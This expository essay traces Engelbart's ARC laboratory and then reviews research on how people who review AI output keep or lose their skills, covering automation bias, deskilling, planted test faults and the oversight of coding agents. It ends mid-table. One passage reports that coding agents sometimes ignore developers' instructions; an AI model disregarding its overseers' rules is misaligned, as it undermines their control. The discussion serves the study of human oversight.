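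Outside users also influenced larger changes. ARC had assumed that everyone would quickly become an expert. After two years of experience with ARPANET users, it made the command language more consistent and added features for beginners. Co-evolution could reach beyond the laboratory, but in a weaker form. A programmer at ARC who disliked a command could often change it, while outside users had to ask ARC's developers, who decided whether to make the change.

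### Competing explanations for ARC's decline

By early 1973 English had moved to the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a new laboratory a few miles away, and several colleagues moved there too. According to *A USB interface to the "Mother of All Demos" keyset* (2025), they worked on the Alto, an early personal computer with a mouse and a keyset almost identical to ARC's. Some of them disagreed with Engelbart about the future of computing. He wanted teams to share large machines over a network, while PARC was building a computer for each person.

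ARC still had staff after these departures. The Stanford Research Institute report lists 55 people who worked on the laboratory's main contract between May 1972 and June 1974. But the laboratory had lost the engineer chiefly responsible for the mouse and keyset, and a well-funded neighbour was now developing ARC's ideas in another direction.

Thierry Bardini's history of the laboratory, *Bootstrapping* (2000), also describes strain among the staff. Engelbart experimented with ARC's own organisation through initiatives including PODAC, a programme for developing the staff and how they worked together. He also became enthusiastic about est, a self-improvement course then popular in California, which some colleagues took up and others resented.

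Money was probably a more immediate problem. ARPA contracts had been ARC's main support since 1970, and the staff expected a wider range of sponsors from July 1974. They presented this as a welcome trend, but a shortage of resources had already stopped the Analysis group's work and ended special courses for clerical staff.

Other explanations concern NLS itself. Bardini argues that ARC's designers imagined a user much like themselves, and that real users became central only at PARC. An episode at PARC supports him. Tim Mott, who worked for a textbook publisher owned by Xerox, judged that a system modelled on NLS would not suit the company's editors. He and Larry Tesler, a PARC researcher, watched the editors at work and built a simpler program. But Bardini slightly overstates the contrast, because at about the same time ARC was collecting complaints from outside users and changing its commands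 in response.

Engelbart thought that designers cared too much about making systems easy to learn. If people perform an operation constantly, he argued, greater speed is worth the training it requires. He pointed out that nobody expects to learn to drive without instruction, and he predicted that serious users would spend something like "years of special training" on their computer languages. According to *Of Mice And Men*, from the Chicago public radio station WBEZ, he later compared Apple's simplified products to a tricycle, which needs no training and is fine for a trip around the block.

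The comparison with driving is fair for someone who uses a system all day, but drivers can use their skill in almost any car, while much of what people learned about NLS was useful only where NLS was available. Their employers had to pay for the training before seeing any benefit. Watson also acknowledged in the Stanford Research Institute report that an expert in one part of such a system would be a beginner in others.

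Cost made adoption harder still. ARC's users shared a large computer, and the laboratory wrote software to limit how many people from each group could log in at once. An organisation that wanted NLS had to pay for access, equipment and training, and accept some disruption to its work.

The success of simple personal computers, often part of the story, helps to explain why NLS did not spread later, but not why ARC lost its home at SRI. Apple did not sell a computer with a mouse until 1983, six years after SRI sold the rights to NLS. WBEZ reports that Apple never considered including the keyset, because it was costly, clumsy and complicated, and because Steve Jobs wanted customers to understand a computer within minutes.

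After the sale, Tymshare pushed Engelbart aside. He described this as sitting in a corner and becoming invisible, according to *A USB interface to the "Mother of All Demos" keyset*. His broader explanation, already given in his 1973 paper, was that people who build computers take too narrow a view of the human side. The reception of NLS gives this some support, but the explanation is hard to test because any refusal to adopt the system could count as evidence that people had neglected the human side, even if the system was not worth the trouble to them.

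The laboratory probably collapsed mainly because its funding shrank and key staff left. NLS also took effort to learn and to fit into other people's work, which helps explain why too few outside users came to depend on it to sustain the research.

### Failures of method and of circumstance

Some of ARC's troubles, including poor terminals, unreliable funding and its director's interest in est, had little to do with co-evolution. Cheaper display terminals a few years earlier might have given NLS a much fairer trial.

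The difficulty of passing on working habits stems more directly from the method itself. When a group develops its tools and routines together, each comes to depend on the other, so people who receive only the software get much less than the group has. The mouse spread easily because people could use it without adopting anything else from ARC. The folklore notes described habits that made sense to the people who had developed them, and distant users had little reason to keep the notes.

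Constant improvement also requires people to keep learning. When the laboratory offered seminars, ARC's staff preferred to get on with their work, even though they had more reason than anyone to master new features. Slower change would have left them less to learn, but it would also have lost some of the speed that Engelbart hoped to gain from bootstrapping.

The lack of measurement was partly due to a problem that any programme of co-evolution will face: as North found, comparisons become difficult when tools change the tasks themselves. But ARC also chose to put supporting users ahead of evaluation when money was short, which left it with less evidence to show a sceptical sponsor.

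Engelbart's experiments on his own staff raised another difficulty, because improving the human system meant asking colleagues to change how they dealt with one another. They could test a new command and discard it the next day, but an experiment with their working relationships was harder to undo. A less intrusive programme might have avoided the worst of the strain, though any group that deliberately changes its roles and customs needs its members' consent.

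ARC was especially vulnerable to staff departures because so much of its knowledge stayed in people's heads. NLS could link a piece of code to the reasoning behind it, but new programmers had only limited introductory documents and learned everything else from experienced colleagues, so each experienced programmer who left also meant one fewer person to teach them. Van Nouhuys and Bair thought relying on colleagues in this way might be tolerable as long as the group of programmers was "neither too small nor too large".

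## How reviewers of automated systems keep or lose competence

Psychologists who studied people supervising automatic machinery in chemical plants, cockpits and airport security found that supervising a machine can weaken the skills the supervisor needs. ARC's staff largely avoided this problem because they still wrote their programs themselves, with help from NLS. An AI system takes over much of the work that once taught people how to judge such work, so a reviewer's tools and routines have to maintain skills that the system makes less necessary day to day.

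### What a competent reviewer can do

A competent reviewer has at least four abilities, and an employer can test each one separately:

- Recognising faults: the tester plants known faults among real outputs and counts how many the reviewer spots. This gives the recognition rate, the probability that a reviewer who examines a faulty output sees that it is faulty. The tester also has to count the good outputs that the reviewer rejects, since anyone can score 100 per cent by rejecting everything.
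- Judging independently of the system: the reviewer decides some cases alone and others with a wrong answer from the system in view. If the wrong answer makes them much less accurate, their judgment leans on the system.
- Knowing when one is unsure: the reviewer says how confident they are in each decision. Of the decisions they call 90 per cent certain, about nine in ten should turn out to be right.
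- Being able to intervene: in a drill, the reviewer has to correct the output, stop the system or take over the work in the time that a real fault would allow.

A person can keep some of these abilities and lose others. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) quotes a medical physicist who worked with AI planning software: "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." The physicist could still find things to disagree with but had become less sure of their own judgment, so more practice at spotting faults might not have helped.

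### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. She wrote mainly about process plants, where computers had begun to run operations that people used to control by hand. Designers often considered operators unreliable and automated whatever they could. Operators kept the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they also had to monitor the system and take over when it failed.

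Monitoring an automated process does not exercise the skills needed to take it over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Yet the operator has to step in when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

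An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since they can copy figures without taking them in. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor's task is impossible when the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, because the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only ask whether the results look acceptable.

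She also saw that the damage might take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and could rely on those skills, but their successors would never have learned them. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments but measured none of this herself. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that in three fields that depend heavily on technology, machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Not all of her argument applies to people who check AI output. Someone reading a draft report has time to look things up and does not have to steady a chemical reaction within minutes. But a reviewer's knowledge can fade in the same way, faults can become so rare that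 reviewers struggle to stay attentive, and the reasoning behind an output can be too complex to follow.

### Rare faults and ready answers

Fatigue only partly explains why people miss rare faults. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

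Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

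Wolfe and colleagues concluded in a 2007 paper that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target, while their ability to tell a target from its background stays about the same. Wanting more evidence is often sensible, because most apparent sightings of a very rare thing are mistakes. But it means that when a system improves and its errors become rarer, a reviewer can catch a smaller share of them, even if the reviewer has forgotten nothing.

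Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and its reviewers miss faults at the rates in the 2005 experiment. If 100 outputs are faulty, the reviewers miss 16. If a better version produces only 10 faulty outputs, they miss 3. Their miss rate rises from 16% to 30%, but the organisation is still safer unless the faults that remain are much more serious.

Automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily, damages independent judgment more directly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82 to 46 per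 cent.

Automation bias can appear the first time someone uses a system. Deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice, should take longer and show up when the machine is off. Researchers can measure automation bias by giving reviewers a wrong answer from the machine, and deskilling by having them work without the machine.

### Does unaided skill decline?

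The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they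 examined without it in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The cause of the drop is much less certain than the drop itself. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. If busier doctors worked faster, they could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

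Another result raises the same doubt. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. If it helps that much, doctors using it should have beaten their old rate. Perhaps something else, such as a change in the patients or the pace of work, lowered detection in the second period whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups were already performing worse after using it.

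Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation, because doctors did nearly half of the examinations in the second period without AI. A doctor with decades of experience probably wouldn't forget what an adenoma looks like in those three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them.

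A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

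| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first period and the last, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

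These results do not directly contradict the Polish ones. Among experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so the two intervals overlap. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI by the time of the final measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may set in while doctors use AI in their work and disappear once they stop. If so, doctors could recover after a hospital gives up the software, but people whose job is to review AI output could not recover this way while they remain in that job.

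Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though doctors may improve over so long a period for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That study is a reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it does not show that AI generally makes experienced professionals worse.

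### Skills that never form

The evidence is stronger for people who use AI while still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could write the full solution to both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

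People who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than those who had not, or about 15 per cent of the available marks (Shen and Tamkin put it at 17 per cent). They were not significantly faster on average, but they all finished both tasks, whereas four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap was largest in debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), which is close to what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do.

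Participants probably learned partly from running into errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to learn the concept before they could continue. When an assistant produces correct code, its users don't make the mistakes that would have taught them to recognise faulty code.

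A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but more than half of them had been programming for at least seven years. People who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience. This matters for reviewers because experienced staff also have to learn new material whenever a system or its subject changes.

The experiment covered one library and about an hour of work. The quiz followed immediately, so it did not measure what people would remember months later. Participants were paid the same however much they learned and were told to work as fast as possible. In a real job, they might have taken more care to understand code they would have to maintain.

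Larger and more varied studies broadly agree, though they provide weaker evidence about causes. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a controlled experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but they may have been struggling already. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had appeared on team lists for two elite competitions. Perhaps people who reach that level use AI in addition to practising, or perhaps only those who kept practising reach it.

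Employers could easily miss a reviewer's loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data organisations collect about AI use measure how well people work with it, but not what they are learning to do unaided. A manager who sees a reviewer approve more cases each week cannot tell whether the reviewer has become more skilled or less careful.

### A year with AI in radiation oncology

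Ehsan and colleagues observed this over a year at a hospital group that had adopted AI software for planning radiation treatment. Their study included 42 doctors, physicists, treatment planners and administrators. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched staff think aloud during 52 working sessions.

The software succeeded by the usual measures, cutting planning time by 15 per cent and slightly improving the plans. But a planner who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting," and explained that an inner alarm that used to go off when a plan was wrong now went off less often. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at planning by hand. In a workshop, Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of staff to make a plan without AI, and the staff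 took longer than they once had.

Most of this evidence is self-reported. The study had no comparison group, and the informal workshop exercise had no proper measurement from before the software arrived. People who have heard that AI causes deskilling may notice every lapse and blame the software. The staff also still caught faults. One doctor said that in a single month the team had found 23 violations of radiation dose limits that the AI had missed.

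Still, the study gives a plausible picture of how the four abilities might weaken at different times. Staff considered fewer alternatives before anyone reported being slower at manual work, and the quality of the plans stayed acceptable throughout. Experienced staff grew more careful with unusual cases, while some newer colleagues felt secure even with complex cases, which suggests they were worse at knowing when to be unsure. But the evidence on that ability is the weakest, because none of these studies systematically compared people's confidence with their accuracy.

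### Hiding test faults in real work

Several industries have ways to protect these abilities, usually by combining a tool with a routine. Airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees a threat presses a button, and the software then shows a message if the threat was fake. It also alerts screeners when they miss a fake threat.

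The fake threats make targets less rare and give immediate feedback, which real work seldom provides. In laboratory experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. But because the practice worked by making people readier to report a target, it should also produce more false alarms. At an airport, these lead to extra bag searches, and in an organisation that reviews AI output, people would spend time on good work that a reviewer had rejected.

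Evidence that threat projection improves detection at real airports is harder to interpret, because screeners also train on computers away from the checkpoint. It is easier to show that hidden tests can measure performance. The old mammograms that Evans and colleagues inserted into a screening service measured it well, but there were too few of them to make cancer noticeably more common, so they probably did little to keep the radiologists alert. An organisation that wants hidden tests to keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance has to insert many more test faults than measurement alone requires.

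Even measuring a reviewer's recognition rate takes a fair number of planted faults. If a reviewer spots 40 of 50, the best estimate of the rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. Someone also has to write convincing faults, update them as the AI system changes, and make sure none of them gets into real use.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Airports avoid this problem because a fake bomb doesn't make the X-ray machine seem less reliable. A fault planted in an AI system's output looks like the AI's own mistake, so the review software should identify it as a test as soon as the reviewer has made a decision. Otherwise reviewers will misjudge how often, and in what ways, the system goes wrong.

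### Practising without the machine

Pilots can get out of practice at manual flying because the autopilot flies most of a normal flight. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allowed. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and physical control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. The group had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

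A reviewer's work is mostly thinking, so the skills it requires may be the vulnerable ones. The pilots' results also suggest that practice should include the whole job of working out what is going on, not only the final action. For a person reviewing an AI system, this would mean handling some cases from start to finish without it.

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process normally behaves, but learning to react quickly requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies.

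Some of the radiation oncology staff had already started practising without the AI on their own initiative. One made at least one plan a week without it. Another doctor treated three instant approvals in a row as a signal to review a case with the AI off. Nobody measured whether these habits worked. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations unaided and their detection rate still fell, so regular unaided work may not be enough. It may preserve skill only if people try hard at it and find out afterwards what they missed.

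The time lost by doing some cases by hand depends on how much time the AI saves. If it cuts the time for each case by 15 per cent, doing one case in ten by hand reduces the overall saving to 13.5 per cent, which most employers could accept. If the AI does a job in a tenth of the time, the same rule nearly doubles the total working time. Working by hand can also harm patients or customers if people do worse without AI. Practising on old cases with known outcomes avoids that risk and provides the feedback that live work lacks.

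### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's cannot agree with it by default. The software has to hide the AI's answer until then, and the reviewer has to make a real attempt. When the two answers differ, the reviewer has a reason to look again. The organisation also gets a record of how often its reviewers disagree with the system and who turns out to be right.

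Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. In an experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than showing explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and the methods were more helpful to people who enjoy thinking hard. Reviewers who are allowed to choose their own interface may therefore turn these methods off.

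The routine also adds work. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made each decision themselves and then also had to check the computer. Judging first is quick if the answer is a diagnosis or a yes or no, but hardly practical for a program of several thousand lines. In that case, a reviewer could write down beforehand what the program must do and where it is most likely to fail, though the 2021 experiment did not test this.

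A physicist in the radiation oncology study found a more popular version. Each week the team tried to predict the AI's plan before running the software, and whoever came closest won a coffee. This made people think the case through, but predicting what the AI will do is a different skill from judging what it ought to do. The contest would have trained independent judgment better if the prize had gone to the best plan.

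### Training with partial automation

Learners can use AI for some steps of a task and do the skill-building steps themselves. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an automated adviser. When the adviser failed, people who had left the decisions to it were slower to decide for themselves. Those who had kept more control understood the situation better.

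Shen and Tamkin saw a similar difference among the programmers who had the AI assistant. They watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the participants into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
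| Repeatedly had it check and repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, and scored far higher. Those who relied on it to find their errors were the slowest and learned least. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. A study would have to assign approaches at random to show whether the approach itself helps.

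AI already gives partial help in colonoscopy by marking suspicious spots while the doctor steers the camera and decides what to do. The results for trainees are mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those trained with AI later performed better without it than those trained conventionally. But the inexperienced doctors in Norway kept no significant benefit after they stopped using AI. Both studies included so few doctors that a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference.

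Partial help also depends on learners not asking for more. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people used AI more often when access cost them less. A training tool could therefore make learners attempt a step before it helps, or give a hint before the full answer. This slows the work, and a learner with a deadline may switch to another AI system without these limits.

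## Review tools developed together with their reviewers

A manager could introduce hidden test faults, unaided practice or a judge-first rule without consulting reviewers. Under Engelbart's method, reviewers and toolmakers would change the software and the routines together and learn from each round. In the closest modern test of this method, Faas and colleagues spent three months at a German university with eight tutors who reviewed an AI system's conversations with students.

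### The tutors' task

The tutors worked on a statistics course for computer scientists. They held weekly classes, graded exercises and oversaw a chatbot that 159 students used to discuss set problems. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, look for anything the chatbot should have done differently, and write feedback. The students had 2,493 interactions with the chatbot, far more than the tutors could read closely, so the tutors chose which ones to review.

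Faas and colleagues used action research, in which researchers study a problem by helping to change it through cycles of planning, acting and checking the results. One researcher sat silently in the tutors' weekly meetings and took notes. The tutors filled in questionnaires four times during the term. After six and twelve weeks, they attended one-hour workshops, where they wrote down their experiences and sorted them into themes in groups of four. None of the researchers helped to run the course, which should have made it easier for the tutors to complain.

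The study judged the work by five criteria from an earlier paper by Faas and others, which drew on research into what makes jobs good or bad. Their initials spell SMART:

- Stimulating: the work uses a variety of skills and seems worth doing.
- Mastery: overseers understand the AI system and their own role, and find out how well they are doing.
- Autonomous: they have some choice about how and when to work.
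- Relational: they have contact with colleagues and with the people the system affects.
- Tolerable: the workload is manageable, and it is clear which tasks belong to the person and which to the AI.

These criteria concern the overseers' experience, but Faas and colleagues argue that a badly designed oversight job can make oversight fail. Someone who finds the work pointless will struggle to keep paying attention.

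At the first workshop the tutors mostly disliked the repetition, which they called "boring" and "tedious". They had few complaints about their workload or freedom, but they did not know whether their feedback did any good. One said the task didn't feel like a tutor's job, because tutors are there to help students.

### Six changes in week 9

The researchers used these complaints to design five new features for the review software, and also changed the assistant. They built the new version with help from Claude Code, an AI programming tool whose output they checked, and had it ready by week 9, three weeks after the workshop.

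| Change | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation Filter | Let tutors pick conversations by features such as length, for more variety and control | Seven of the eight tutors valued it |
| Save-For-Later | Let tutors put a conversation aside and return to it | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Feedback Inbox | Give tutors comments on the feedback they had written | Welcome, but too infrequent |
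| Peer Sharing | Let tutors post a conversation, with a comment, for the other tutors | Created "a sense of community", one tutor said |
| Student Messaging | Let tutors write to a student to clear up a mistake | Students could not reply; tutors used it mainly to make more targeted corrections |
| AI Behaviour Change | Let tutors see their feedback alter the assistant | Helped tutors see the point of the task, but happened only once |

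Some tutors used the new features in ways nobody had planned. One sent feedback for the AI through Student Messaging, because the normal form covered a whole conversation and the tutor wanted to point to a particular message. The tutors also revealed that they had shared anonymised conversations through private channels before Peer Sharing existed. A shared space inside the software at least keeps such discussions where the whole team can find them, much like ARC's Journal, the permanent file of messages and documents in NLS.

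In Engelbart's terms, these habits belong to the human system, and a second round of design could have built on them. The tutors suggested many changes, including a way to comment on a whole group of similar conversations at once and a quick thumbs up or down for cases where a written comment would add nothing. But the term ended, so the study completed only one cycle.

The questionnaire results were mixed. Ratings of mastery rose between the workshops for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. However, the three mastery questions covered whether tutors got feedback on their performance from the task itself, whether they got it from other people, and whether they had clear goals. A new inbox of comments could raise those ratings without making the tutors better at spotting bad answers.

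Ratings of connection to others stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, even though the tutors praised Peer Sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that some contact with colleagues made the tutors notice how little contact the task offered. The questions may provide a simpler explanation. One of the two relational items asked whether the tutor's work was likely to affect other people's lives significantly, and a page for sharing chats with colleagues would not change that answer.

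The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, and it introduced six changes at once, so the questionnaires cannot show which change had which effect, or whether the end of term affected the answers. The tutors had used the new version for only about three weeks, and some of their enthusiasm may have been because it was new. The workshops are more useful as evidence of what the tutors found wrong with the job and what they did about it.

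### Why the interface was not enough

For most of the term, the tutors' feedback did not affect the assistant. The lecturer wanted to know how good the feedback was, and how it might change the assistant's answers, before students saw the results. In week 9 the researchers condensed the most common complaints into a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. They instructed the assistant to explain context briefly and to give hints that revealed less of the solution.

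At least one tutor noticed the difference, but at the second workshop all eight were still unsure what their feedback achieved. One asked whether anyone would use their reviews to improve the assistant. Faas and colleagues conclude that the tutors' missing sense of impact was "not an interface problem but an oversight problem". A better interface can make reviewing more varied and sociable, but it cannot replace a working link from reviewers' corrections to the system's behaviour. ARC had such a link in the bug reports that NLS users sent to its developers.

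The lecturer's caution was reasonable, because the tutors contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. One tutor realised they had criticised the assistant for opposite things in two conversations. The tutors asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that software can show people where they disagree and give them a place to discuss it, but that someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave. Until that decision is made, there is no agreed definition of a fault, so nobody can count the faults that reviewers miss.

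A course team might avoid this problem by running each revised prompt on old conversations and showing tutors the original and new answers. Tutors would see how their feedback had changed the answers, and no student would receive an untested change. The comparison would also give tutors concrete examples to argue about when setting a standard. The study did not try this.

### Counting faults

Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. Other recent studies have measured how an AI aid affects how well people review, but not the effect of developing the aid jointly with reviewers.

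The most detailed account is *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), which describes a review system at Anoki, a company that generates 15-second video adverts from online shops' product pages. Reviewers go through each advert scene by scene and answer six questions, including whether the product looks right and whether the script makes unsupported claims. AI "judges" look for the same problems, and reviewers accept or reject each finding and add any problems the judges missed.

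On 60 adverts, reviewers who saw the judges' findings marked the product as wrong in 58 per cent of scenes, compared with 26 per cent for two reviewers who didn't see them. One reviewer saw the same adverts both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57 per cent of scenes when shown the findings and 19 per cent when not. As the session without the findings went on, this reviewer marked fewer scenes and spent less time on each advert.

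The findings made people mark more scenes, but it is unknown how many of the extra marks were correct. Reviewers accepted 75 per cent of the product judge's findings, but only 46 per cent of its flags were correct in a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the judge's output. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the reviewed adverts probably contained more defects than the separate set, which would make more of the flags correct. They also say they cannot tell how much of the agreement was misplaced trust.

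When an Anoki reviewer confirms a problem, the software opens a tool for repairing that scene, line or caption, and the repaired advert comes back for another review. Reviewers can therefore see the effect of their work, which the tutors could not. But the repair changes only that advert, so the same fault can appear in the next one unless someone also changes the system that generates the adverts.

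Two other studies had clearer standards for a correct answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors, including 55 per cent of the largest and 29 per cent of the smallest. They wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a creditor has met the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People who used it were 6 per cent more accurate on average and took over 25 per cent less time on each requirement.

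A study of joint development could use the same kind of test before and after each round of changes. If the tutors had reviewed a set of conversations with known faults in week 6 and another such set in week 12, Faas and colleagues could have said whether the tutors did the job better as well as finding it more pleasant.

### Developers who oversee coding agents

Software developers can often change what they oversee more directly than the tutors could. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about working with software agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks largely on their own. All three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers.

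The developers oversaw agents at four stages. Before giving an agent a task, some restricted what it could do, for example by listing files it must never delete. They then planned the work with it and split it into small pieces. While it ran, they could watch its actions and stop it, though they rarely did. Afterwards they reviewed the code, which was the stage they talked about most.

One developer kept a file of instructions that helped the agent understand the project, and described "constantly maintaining, improving, and iterating" it. A developer who sees an agent repeat a mistake can add a rule to such a file that same afternoon. This doesn't always work, because agents sometimes ignore instructions, and many of the developers hardly used this method. One left the settings alone, and another used an agent that a different team had set up.

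Some developers also reorganised their work around the agents. One found that watching and criticising every step was too slow, and began settling the requirements, technical specification and interface design before the agent wrote any code. Using the agent had led to a new routine, which in turn gave the agent more detailed instructions. But each developer worked out these changes largely alone, whereas ARC's members shared their routines and could rewrite the software.

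The developers relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed finished code. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read, and they call for debate about which are safe.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
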